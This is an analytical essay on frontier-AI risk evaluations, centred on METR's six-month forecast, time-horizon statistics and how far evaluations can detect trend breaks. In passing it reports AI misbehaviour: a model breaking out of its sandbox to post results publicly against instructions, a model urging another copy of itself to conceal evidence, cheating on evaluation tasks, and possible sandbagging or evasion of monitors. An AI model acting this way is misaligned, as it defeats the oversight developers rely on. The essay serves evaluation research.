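$$1-(1-p)^n$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a behavior that occurs in a fraction $p$ of responses, testers need about $3/p$ responses. Anthropic's monitoring detected attempts to get round restrictions in less than 0.01% of responses. Even at exactly 0.01%, testers would need about 30,000 responses, drawn from work as long and varied as real use. Anthropic had trouble imitating very long sessions in its automated tests, and letting only a few people use the model during the review also limited the variety of situations observed.

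OpenAI's existing tests similarly had not revealed how persistently its long-running model would work around obstacles during limited internal use. On one task, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then submitted the results to a public project on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and at least six later record-setting entries cite it. So a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use had already affected work outside the company, though the effect was harmless this time.

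OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action on its own. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. OpenAI doesn't say how long the original tests or the second round took.

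Anthropic's 24 hours seems to be the only published length for such a review. Delaney and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's safety framework describes possible safeguards for high-stakes internal use, and that OpenAI's requires safeguards to withstand both malicious insiders and misaligned models, but neither passage sets a review period. Delaney and colleagues want developers to write a risk report arguing that a model is safe whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier one internally. This goes further than the California and New York laws that now cover internal use.

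Under the version of its policy in force that February, Anthropic had to publish a discussion within 30 days of determining that an internal model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. In the forum post on Mythos, the critic points out that the policy doesn't specify when Anthropic must make that determination. Anthropic published its discussion 42 days after staff began using Mythos Preview. If the rule covered the model, Anthropic met the deadline only if it made the determination on or after 8 March, nearly two weeks after that use began. The critic wasn't sure that Anthropic had broken the rule, but thought that the determination should come before internal use.

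Since the short reviews missed so much, the record of internal use may be the most useful thing a developer can give an outside evaluator. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI told METR about its internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR warned that a much cleaner record from a future model could make it more worried, because the model might have learned to evade the monitoring. METR thought evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell whether it had, which a traditional test before release couldn't provide.

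### What a test at release adds

The version of a model tested before internal use may never be released to the public. Anthropic changed the training of Mythos Preview several times in response to the incidents, and didn't see the same severe misbehaviour in the final version. A tester who had seen only the February version would have judged the final one too harshly. Testing an early version can also make the final model look safer than it is, because later training may add abilities. An early version may also be faulty. METR repeated its tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because of a possible bug in the checkpoint.

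This is a particular problem for outside evaluators, who can't repeat weeks of work on every version. Even now, they don't always get the finished model. For Mythos 5, Anthropic gave them versions with and without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. The biologists and chemists in its weapons tests mostly used an earlier version without that training. Anthropic did not compare that version directly with the final model, though it expected the two to have similar dangerous abilities.

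The case for release testing is strongest for misuse, because most misuse requires public access and the filters meant to prevent it are part of the public product. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but more filters. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 blocks responses in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and that a weaker model answers in most of those cases. Testing the weights alone can't show how well such filters withstand attack.

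Release can also create new ways for a model to cause harm through its own actions. In April, Anthropic left harm from external use out of its assessment of Mythos Preview because the model was not generally available. When it released Fable 5 in June, Anthropic had to consider whether the model might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions inside major governments. Anthropic still judged the overall risk to be very low.

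## August to November 2025: METR's six-month forecast

In November 2025, METR became the first evaluator to specify the period covered by a finding of no catastrophic risk. It judged that OpenAI's models were unlikely to enable automated AI research or rogue replication during the next six months. In its work on GPT-5 three months earlier, METR had also looked beyond the model it was testing, but it had described the future in terms of capability instead of time. It soon saw a problem with that approach.

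### GPT-5 and the next small step

METR worked on GPT-5 for three weeks before the model's release on 7 August 2025. OpenAI listed METR's four tentative conclusions in the system card, the safety document it publishes with a new model. The first three were that GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, to be capable of rogue replication, or to be able to sabotage AI development or strategically mislead researchers about its abilities. The fourth was that these conclusions held "with some margin" and would probably still hold after "further incremental development", such as an improvement no greater than the one from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5.

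METR looked ahead partly because, as its January essay on internal use implied, the best time to act on a significant risk would already have passed by the time it got access to a model. It therefore thought evaluators should assess risk before or during training, and leave a margin for further development. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) presents the GPT-5 work as a big step forward in assessing "near-future models" as well as new ones, but warns that extending it to much more capable models would take considerable work.

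At the time, METR estimated o3's time horizon at an hour and a half and GPT-5's at two and a quarter hours. By that measure, an incremental improvement multiplied the time horizon by up to 1.5, so the conclusion covered models with horizons of up to about three hours and 20 minutes. OpenAI had released GPT-5 a little under four months after o3.

Nobody can apply this conclusion without doing the work it was supposed to save. Suppose OpenAI finishes a new model in October. The August conclusion covers it if the improvement is small enough, but someone has to test the new model to find that out, and then OpenAI has a new result and no longer needs the old one. The conclusion is also very hard to refute, because an October model that turned out to be dangerous would probably also have improved by more than the definition allows.

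METR acknowledged this circularity in a footnote to its November report. It wrote that evaluators should ideally define forward-looking assessments by inputs, such as calendar time or increases in compute, and that it would do so from then on. Anyone can check whether six months have passed, and a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts. But such a forecast can be wrong, because time and compute predict capability only while some trend connects them. METR chose six months of calendar time, on the condition that there was no exceptional increase in compute.

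The old definition still had one use, which was to let METR treat GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a low-risk increment before asking what might come next. OpenAI released the model on 19 November, and its time horizon was only 18% longer than GPT-5's. Several small increments can add up to a large one, which matters for the conclusions that developers carried over from one model to the next in 2026.

### From 2 hours 42 minutes to 20 hours

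METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the largest budget it had used in any evaluation, 32 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Tokens beyond the first 5 million helped only modestly. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 75 to 350 minutes. It found this compatible with both the long-run trend, in which horizons double every seven months, and a newer trend, in which they double every four months.

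Some of METR's choices may have made its estimate of the time horizon too low. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and METR's staff confirmed 14 and scored them as failures. Counting these runs as successes would have raised the horizon to about 3 hours and 50 minutes. Leaving out seven tasks that seemed broken or unclear would have raised it to 3 hours and 28 minutes. Both changes together would have raised it to 5.25 hours, with an interval of 2 to 17.4 hours.

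METR thought that even 17.4 hours "still seems far from concerning". But that is close to the ceiling METR later set for the following spring, and it describes the model as it was in November. The figure is probably too high, because a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, and METR had looked for broken tasks only among those the model failed.

METR then projected the horizon forward using a *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeating an analysis on many altered copies of the data. A program makes each copy by drawing at random from the real data, and it can draw the same item more than once, so one copy might contain a hard task three times and leave out an easy one. For the original trend, Kwa and colleagues drew families of similar tasks, then tasks within those families, then individual runs.

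For each copy $i$, METR estimated both the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, $h_i$, and the doubling time of OpenAI's models over the past years, $d_i$. It kept the two together and extended the line. In symbols, the projected horizon $t$ days after release is

$$H_i(t) = h_i \times 2^{(t+60)/d_i}$$

METR allowed 60 days for OpenAI's internal head start. This allowance raises every projected horizon by about 22% if the doubling time is seven months, and by about 41% if it is four. METR chose this figure before OpenAI had told it anything about the head start. METR wrote that confidential information it received later allowed a more confident determination.

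For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, which only one in 40 exceeded. For April 2026, this was 13 hours and 25 minutes. METR noted that there were many ways to make such a projection, and that most of those based on the past trend gave an upper bound below 20 hours. It adopted 20 hours as its ceiling. The extra margin is useful because the six months from publication ended on 19 May, not in April. If the doubling time were four months, 13 hours and 25 minutes would grow to about 16 hours in another month.

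### Why METR thought 20 hours was too little

METR argued that a model with a 20-hour horizon would still fall short of posing either danger. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), METR thought the activities involved were much harder than 20-hour tasks. OpenAI's own tests also put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

As examples of what such a model couldn't do reliably, METR listed software projects that it thought would take an expert more than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it and writing an efficient solver for a complicated version of tic-tac-toe. A model at the ceiling would fail at such projects at least half the time. Its 80% horizon would be about five hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon, so it would also fail more than one time in five at day-long tasks such as building an expert AI for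 a new board game.

METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on two of the long projects: a program that tells people when and where to look at the stars, and a text adventure game. All ten attempts failed, including three at each project by an earlier checkpoint, though one attempt made notable progress on the stargazing program. This is good evidence that the model was well below the ceiling in November, but it doesn't show what a model at the ceiling could do.

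For that, METR relied on its experience that agents do worse in practice than on benchmarks. Its strongest evidence was a randomized trial from early 2025, in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in their own projects. According to METR's summer progress report, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they thought the tools were making them faster. METR also ran an agent on a few of the same tasks. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

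These results support the claim that benchmark scores overstated models' usefulness in early 2025. But the leading models then had time horizons of about an hour, and METR was applying the same conclusion to models whose horizons might reach 20 hours. The gap between scores and usefulness could have narrowed in the meantime. METR called the trial a snapshot of one setting, and its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes a larger study, with around 40 developers, that it was running by the autumn.

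METR makes a separate argument about rogue replication, based on reliability. If an agent at the ceiling had to complete ten five-hour tasks in a row, with an 80% chance of success at each, its chance of completing them all would be $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. A real operation could easily have more than ten steps, and people would be trying to stop it.

One objection is that an AI system can try many times. With an 11% chance per attempt, 20 independent attempts would give it a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. METR's conclusion therefore seems to depend on failed attempts making later success less likely, for example by alerting the developer or the police. That is plausible for an agent that has to hide, but a 50% or 80% time horizon doesn't measure the effect of a failed attempt.

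### What OpenAI told METR, and when

METR could test the model but couldn't see how OpenAI had trained it or what else the company had. It sent OpenAI a list of questions, as it had for GPT-5. METR published a summary of the unverified answers, which it called *developer assurances*.

| OpenAI's assurance | What METR needed it for |
|---|---|
| It had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities. It had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. | To assume that training had not made the test results misleading |
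| The measured capabilities fitted the trend in effective training compute. There was no particular reason to think GPT-5's written reasoning harder to monitor than METR would assume. | To assume that the model was not suddenly much better at underperforming on purpose or tampering with tests |
| It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results. It had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. | To assume that OpenAI's researchers saw the same picture |
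| It did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work. The model could not perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. | To assume that the model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage OpenAI's safety, security or evidence |
| Confidential information | To support the assumptions behind the 20-hour ceiling |

OpenAI's assurance about techniques and tools had changed since August. For GPT-5, OpenAI had stated that there were no known techniques or tools that would drastically improve performance. In November, it stated that it had shared any such techniques or tools, so some may have existed. This matters for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because OpenAI had trained it to use *compaction*, which lets a model continue a task beyond the amount of text it can take in at once. OpenAI found that compaction helped in long cybersecurity tests, and noted that METR might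 not have made full use of it. METR tried a simple version, which seemed to do worse than its usual scaffold, but METR couldn't compare the two on exactly the same tasks.

METR also had little independent evidence that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. It expected the model could easily recognise METR's tasks as tests. It examined 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning, using a monitor on some and human review on others. The monitor flagged seven, all false alarms. In earlier work, the same monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of deliberate underperformance. METR found no sign that the model was holding back, but said its evidence was weak. It gave more weight to the scores being consistent with other benchmarks and OpenAI's expectations.

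The conclusion extends to models that OpenAI would develop later, but the published summary includes no commitment by OpenAI to tell METR if its practices change. METR dealt with this by limiting the conclusion to OpenAI and making it conditional on there being no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or exceptional increase in compute. METR also noted that it had been making forward projections for only eight months, so the trend might prove less informative than it hoped.

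METR got the first checkpoint on 4 November and sent OpenAI its questions the next day. OpenAI answered the most critical ones on the 10th. The bug notice followed on the 12th, and METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on the 14th. OpenAI published its system card on the 18th, and METR's report came out with the model on the 19th, 15 days after METR got the first checkpoint.

So METR had two days between the bug notice and its first draft, and a week before publication. On its page about time horizons, METR estimates that such an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, although the runs could in theory finish in about a day. METR collected the main results after the notice, but some of the supporting evidence came from the early checkpoint, including the review of failed runs and most of the attempts at the 20-hour projects.

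OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the report, because METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it changed none of its conclusions. But it warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

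### How long the conclusion could last

METR fixed the period at six months and asked how high the time horizon could get. The lifetime formula from Larch's calendar runs the other way: it fixes a danger level, multiplies the doubling time by the number of doublings left, and subtracts the head start. The formula is a simplification of METR's projection and does not come from METR. METR thought that the danger lies above 20 hours, so using 20 hours as the danger level gives a minimum. From two hours and 42 minutes to 20 hours is a factor of 7.4, or 2.9 doublings. With a head start of two months, the lifetimes in months are:

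| Measured horizon | Doublings to 20 hours | Lifetime at a 7-month doubling | Lifetime at a 4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes (low end) | 4.0 | 26.0 | 14.0 |
| 2 hours 42 minutes (estimate) | 2.9 | 18.2 | 9.6 |
| 350 minutes (high end) | 1.8 | 10.4 | 5.1 |

METR's six months look cautious in five of the six cases and slightly too long in the last. That last case isn't very far-fetched, since 350 minutes is inside METR's confidence interval and METR's result was compatible with a four-month doubling time. When METR counted the cheating and dropped the doubtful tasks, it got five and a quarter hours, which would give a similar lifetime of 5.7 months at the faster rate.

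The danger level is the least certain input. Kwa and colleagues had considered a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of human work, and could not rule out that a model at that level would be capable of catastrophic harm. Starting from the estimate of two hours and 42 minutes, a threshold of 167 hours instead of 20 gives almost 40 months at the slower rate and almost 22 at the faster one. Neither threshold comes from observing a model that became dangerous. METR's choice requires only a level that is safe, which is easier to argue for than the exact point where safety ends.

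The head start could also matter a lot, because the formula subtracts all of it. OpenAI reportedly kept o1 unreleased for ten months. A head start that long would cut the 9.6 months in the table to 1.6. METR was right to ask OpenAI about this, but the answer is confidential, so outsiders can't redo the calculation with the real figure.

### Why METR's ceiling was lower

In the worst case in the table, the formula gives a horizon of about 23 hours after six months. METR's method gave 13 hours and 25 minutes by April, and most variants of it gave less than 20 hours. The difference comes partly from how METR combined the uncertainties and partly from the growth rates it used.

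The table's worst case assumes both a high starting level and fast growth. METR paired the starting level from each copy of the data with the growth rate from the same copy, then took the 97.5th percentile of the combined results. A very high starting level and very fast growth rarely occur together, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises all models' horizons but hardly changes the growth rate.

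METR didn't publish the growth rates from its copies, but the interval that Kwa and colleagues found for leading models, a doubling time of 166 to 240 days around an estimate of 207, allows a rough reconstruction. Counting the 60-day head start, there are 222 days of growth up to the end of April. At the central rate this is 1.07 doublings. A starting level at the high end adds 1.11 doublings, and the fastest rate in the interval adds another 0.26. If the two errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

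$$1.07 + \sqrt{1.11^2 + 0.26^2} \approx 2.21 \text{ doublings}$$

That turns two hours and 42 minutes into 12 and a half hours, less than an hour below METR's figure. Adding the two errors instead of combining them properly would raise the ceiling to nearly 15 hours.

The growth rate matters more than how the errors are combined. If the four-month trend is the true one, a model that starts at 350 minutes passes 20 hours by the end of April. A bootstrap measures how much the fitted trend depends on the particular tasks and runs, but it can't determine whether the last year or two is a better guide than the whole period since 2019. METR's ceiling therefore relied on growth staying closer to the long-run rate, although its own test couldn't rule out the faster one. This weakens the ceiling more than the conclusion, because METR thought the dangers required much more than 20 hours, and 23 hours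 would hardly have changed its mind.

### The same models on a new set of tasks

Two months later, new measurements changed the inputs, although the models were the same. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, is based on 228 tasks instead of 170. On the new set, GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes instead of 138, a rise of 55%. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but for models released since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131, and for those released since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

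METR didn't remeasure GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in that release. If its horizon had risen by the same proportion as GPT-5's, it would have been about four hours and 10 minutes. With the same 20-hour danger level and two-month head start, the formula then gives a lifetime of 12.5 months at a doubling time of 196 days, 7.7 months at 131 days and 4.6 months at 89 days. The shortest lifetime is less than METR's six months. The 89-day estimate, which covers the period since 2024, is based on few models, so it deserves less trust than the others, but it would also best reflect a recent acceleration.

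The formula also treats every doubling as an equal step, which isn't quite right. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's data and estimates how difficult each task was for AI models. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time, so a tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than one from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range, the relation is close to the one METR assumes, so the assumption roughly holds for the calculation from two hours and 42 minutes upward. But part of the past growth in horizons took place in the two-to-30-minute range, so the long-run doubling time may be too short for predicting future growth. If so, the conclusion would last longer than the formula suggests.

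The top of the range was hard to check. For its November report, METR calculated the horizon of an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent's result on every task. That horizon was only about 10 hours, or 15 hours and 35 minutes without the doubtful tasks, even though picking the best result for each task inflates the figure. METR's 20-hour ceiling was therefore beyond what it had shown its tasks could measure. Only 14 of the 170 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just six of those. Within months, it became a practical question whether anyone would notice a model approaching the ceiling.

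METR gave no exact end date, but six months from publication ended on 19 May 2026. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates its next report on a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26 June, more than five weeks later. METR did examine OpenAI's models in the meantime, as part of a wider assessment for which it had access to the most capable internal models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (*Progress Report March*, 2026).

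## November 2025 onwards: how the forecast fared and whether a jump would be seen

METR's six-month forecast ran until 19 May 2026. By then METR had measured three newer OpenAI models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4), and all three seem to have stayed below the forecast's 20-hour ceiling. The comparison requires some care because METR made the forecast with its old set of tasks and measured these models on the new one.

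### Converting the forecast to the new tasks

When METR changed its tasks in January, it added 73, removed 15 and revised 53. Recent models scored higher on the new set, but by very different amounts. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, o3's by 29%, and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by only 11%. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have risen by something between 11% and 55%, METR's figures convert like this:

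| | Old tasks | New tasks, if 11% higher | New tasks, if 55% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's projection for April 2026 | 13.4 hours | 14.9 hours | 20.8 hours |
| METR's ceiling | 20 hours | 22 hours | 31 hours |

GPT-5.2 had a horizon of about 5.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which compiles METR's results. That is well under half of even the lower projection. Metavert ranks GPT-5.2 second among the models of early 2026, behind Claude Opus 4.6. METR had published its result for GPT-5.3-Codex by then, so if the ranking is complete, GPT-5.3-Codex scored no higher than GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 was probably below 16 hours, which puts it under the ceiling in either conversion, but the evidence is indirect. METR added GPT-5.4 on 10 April and did not warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable until 8 May, when it added a stronger Anthropic model.

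This is a modest success for the forecast. METR had projected a level that only one case in 40 should exceed, so staying below it shows only that growth wasn't extreme. METR also never published a horizon for GPT-5.5. The forecast covered models that OpenAI was still using internally, and these may have included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI previewed on 26 June and which may have existed in some version in May.

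### Two Anthropic models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. METR first estimated the model's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 12 hours in March after finding a mistake in its curve fitting.

The square-root calculation that roughly reproduces METR's April figure gives a limit of about nine hours and 20 minutes for 5 February. That becomes between 10 and 14.5 hours on the new tasks, and Opus 4.6 falls inside this range. An Anthropic model had come close to a level that OpenAI had a one-in-40 chance of reaching under METR's method. This doesn't refute the forecast, which METR had limited to OpenAI. Anthropic also started from a higher level, since Opus 4.5 had a horizon of four hours and 49 minutes on the old tasks, against two hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But the forecast would have been too tight as a guide to the whole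 industry.

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and Metavert gives the model's horizon as at least 16 hours. Because this is only a lower limit, it doesn't establish whether the model was above or below a ceiling of 22 to 31 hours. Six months after METR chose 20 hours as a safe upper limit, METR's tasks could no longer be used to tell whether the leading model at another company had exceeded that limit.

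### The risk conclusion after six months

METR's conclusion about risk could have been right even if the forecast was wrong, because METR thought the dangers began at time horizons well above 20 hours. If models with horizons of six or 12 hours had turned out to be much more useful than METR expected, the conclusion could have been wrong despite an accurate forecast.

METR's expectation lost some of its support. It had relied partly on METR's early-2025 trial, in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down. In its progress report for the following winter, METR wrote that newer models seemed to speed developers up materially, but it couldn't say by how much. Some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks, because they didn't want to do the work without AI, so the raw data probably understated the speedup. Others ran several agents at once, which made the time spent on any one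 task hard to interpret. METR concluded that this kind of trial had become unreliable.

Even the high estimates from that spring were well below METR's threshold of a more than tenfold speed-up. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times faster. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought the true figure was about 1.6. In June, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5, a still stronger model, was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. So METR was probably right that OpenAI's models wouldn't enable automated AI research by May. There is less evidence about rogue replication, because speed-ups among researchers have little bearing on it. Six months without a catastrophe don't show that the forecast was right either, since even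 a one-in-ten risk usually doesn't materialize.

### The dispute over Mythos Preview

METR's forecast applied only if there was no trend break, and Mythos Preview let people outside the companies see how hard it is to recognise one. Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The scores had risen along a nearly straight line until Mythos Preview scored above that line.

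Anthropic estimated the size of the change by fitting one slope before a chosen model and another after it. With the break at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* takes its title from the second figure. Opus 4.6 was released two months before Mythos Preview was announced, and two months of growth at 4.28 times the old pace equals about eight and a half months at the old pace.

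The essay also includes a smaller estimate, based on scores its author read off Anthropic's chart as roughly 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. That eight-point gain would have taken about six months at the old pace. At 67.4 points a year, the gain over two months should have been about 11 points, so either the reading or the slope is off, as the author acknowledged. The smaller estimate seems safer, because a line that starts at Opus 4.6 is fitted to very few models.

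Both estimates also depend on public release dates. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, 19 days after the release of Opus 4.6. They must have used Opus 4.6 before its release too, but Anthropic hasn't said for how long, so nobody outside the company can work out the actual gap between the two models.

Todd reported the opposite view, that Mythos Preview was on trend. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, had not published a score for it, but outside estimates placed it close to the existing line. A reader replied that these estimates were based on Anthropic's own scores, converted to Epoch's scale to compare Mythos Preview with models from OpenAI and Google. If that is right, the two sides hardly disagree about the model. It was a large jump for Anthropic, and it was about where people expected the industry's best model to be. Todd noted that Anthropic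 had been behind on this index and might simply have caught up.

METR had projected OpenAI's future from OpenAI's past. A company that catches up with its rivals can make such a forecast wrong even if the industry as a whole stays on trend. Catching up is therefore not reassuring when the question is how long a conclusion about one company stays valid.

Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance and an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times as large, and Anthropic couldn't keep increasing size at that rate. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than help from AI, but said it could not publish the evidence because the details were sensitive. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on the earlier trend line. This fits a one-off gain from a bigger model,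 although Opus 4.7 may have come too early to benefit from Mythos Preview's help.

By November, METR had found that Anthropic's progress over the year to October 2026 was about twice as fast as in the year before, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). So there had been a lasting change of about the size implied by Anthropic's gentler slope.

METR's test in the spring couldn't have settled the dispute. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours and horizons doubled every four months, an on-trend model two months later would reach about 17 hours. Todd estimated about 40 hours for Mythos Preview from the relation between Anthropic's index and METR's earlier results. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives a figure of 87 hours. METR's result of "at least 16" hours is compatible with all three. The result also reached the public 73 days after Anthropic's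 staff first used the model.

### Telling a new trend from a lucky release

One high score may be an outlier. A lasting change in the growth rate matters more for how long a finding stays valid, but takes longer to establish. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such changes in four measures: Epoch's own index, METR's time horizon, a combined score from several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code without outside tools.

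Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The simplest is a straight line,

$$y = a + bt$$

where $t$ is time and $y$ is the score. For time horizons, $y$ is the logarithm of the horizon, so a constant slope $b$ means a constant doubling time. Other curves bend upward gradually, and one of them, the hyperbola, goes to infinity on a particular date. Another option uses two separate lines, one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in text before answering, and one for all other models.

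A flexible curve can fit the past well and still predict badly, so Epoch tested the curves on data they hadn't been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, predicted the results of the next six months, and measured the errors. Then it added the next model and repeated the process.

The pair of lines did best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. Epoch suggested that developers hadn't been training models for that kind of restricted task. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Epoch warned that progress elsewhere might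 not have accelerated as much.

METR's bootstrap assumed steady exponential growth. Epoch tested that assumption and found good evidence that growth had sped up since 2024, which counts against using the seven-month doubling time for a forecast in late 2025. But Epoch couldn't give a precise new growth rate, because several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines.

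Reasoning models arrived in 2024. Kwa and colleagues saw signs of faster growth in March 2025, and Epoch's comparison came out in April 2026. Someone could probably have run the comparison earlier, but any such test needs several models on the new trend, and a conclusion that is valid for six months may expire before those models exist.

### How small a jump a test can detect

Suppose the doubling time drops from four months to two. Two months later, the best horizon has doubled once instead of growing by half a doubling, so it is 1.4 times as long as expected. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 to 350 minutes, which is far too wide to reveal a difference like that. In doublings, its width is

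$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{350}{75}\right) \approx 2.2$$

or about nine months of progress at a four-month doubling time. The same calculation works for other results:

| Model and measurement | 95% interval | Width in doublings | Months of progress at a 4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, old tasks | 75 to 350 minutes | 2.2 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, old tasks | 110 to 1,268 minutes | 3.5 | 14 |
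| Claude Opus 4.5, new tasks | 170 to 729 minutes | 2.1 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 5 to 40 hours | 3.0 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs excluded | 13 to 11,400 hours | 9.8 | 39 |

Comparisons between models can be much more precise than this suggests. METR pointed out that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all models similarly. When it dropped seven doubtful tasks, the horizons of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max both rose by about 28%, and the newer model's percentage lead over the older one stayed the same.

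If two models' errors, measured in doublings, each have a standard deviation $s$ and a correlation $\rho$, the error in the difference between them is

$$s_{\text{difference}} = s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

An interval 2.2 doublings wide corresponds to an $s$ of about 0.57. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the difference between the models is uncertain by about 1.6 doublings in each direction. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9 (a number chosen only for illustration), this uncertainty falls to half a doubling. In that case, METR could easily have detected a rise from 12 hours to 40 hours, which is 1.7 doublings, when the trend predicted half a doubling.

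Models don't always share these errors to the same degree, though. On METR's old tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.1 times GPT-5's, but on the new tasks it was only 1.5 times. The gap shrank by half a doubling, mainly because METR had changed the tasks. A model that has jumped ahead may also be less like its predecessors, so there is less reason to expect their errors to match.

A bigger difficulty is that METR ran out of tasks that were hard enough. Estimating the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half requires tasks that the model fails. METR's January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, though it had human timings for only five of them. The revision lowered the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, but within about two months METR called the new set "nearly saturated". A large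 jump that would be easy to detect in the middle of the range is close to impossible to detect once a model passes almost every task.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the tests that followed

Counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success instead of failure raised METR's estimate of the model's horizon from 11.3 hours to more than 270. That is 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at a four-month doubling time. Excluding the cheating runs gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a very wide interval because it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

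Asking OpenAI for more access to the model would have helped METR little with this, because METR already had the final version, its unedited reasoning, and OpenAI's guide to running it in Codex. METR suspected that the wording of its own prompts and tasks affected how often the model cheated.

METR therefore relied instead on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend. Only the scores could have revealed a break in the trend, because the trend would predict the same result whether or not a break had happened. METR's published summary gives no period for which the conclusion should hold. In November 2025, METR had projected forward from a horizon it trusted, but it had no such starting point in June 2026.

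METR had a similar problem when it tested Mythos 5 that month. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper limit on its abilities. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set a limit. But METR also saw the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, choose poor measures of success. METR called the model "roughly on-trend", partly because of a small amount of information from Anthropic. It again gave no forward period, and said that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information.

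By September, METR's assessments relied even more on the developer's own evidence. METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, all supplied by Anthropic, along with what it knew about trends and earlier models. It used its own tests as a supplement. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten working days of access and used five tasks. It mainly asked whether using the model now would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the model was in development. Neither question concerns the months ahead, which were the main subject of the November 2025 report.

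Anthropic said its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development because of AI. Its system card for Opus 5.5 adds that outside testing was consistent with this. Six weeks later, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had been about twice as fast over the past year. That finding came from a much deeper investigation inside the company, which a ten-day test of one model could hardly have replaced.

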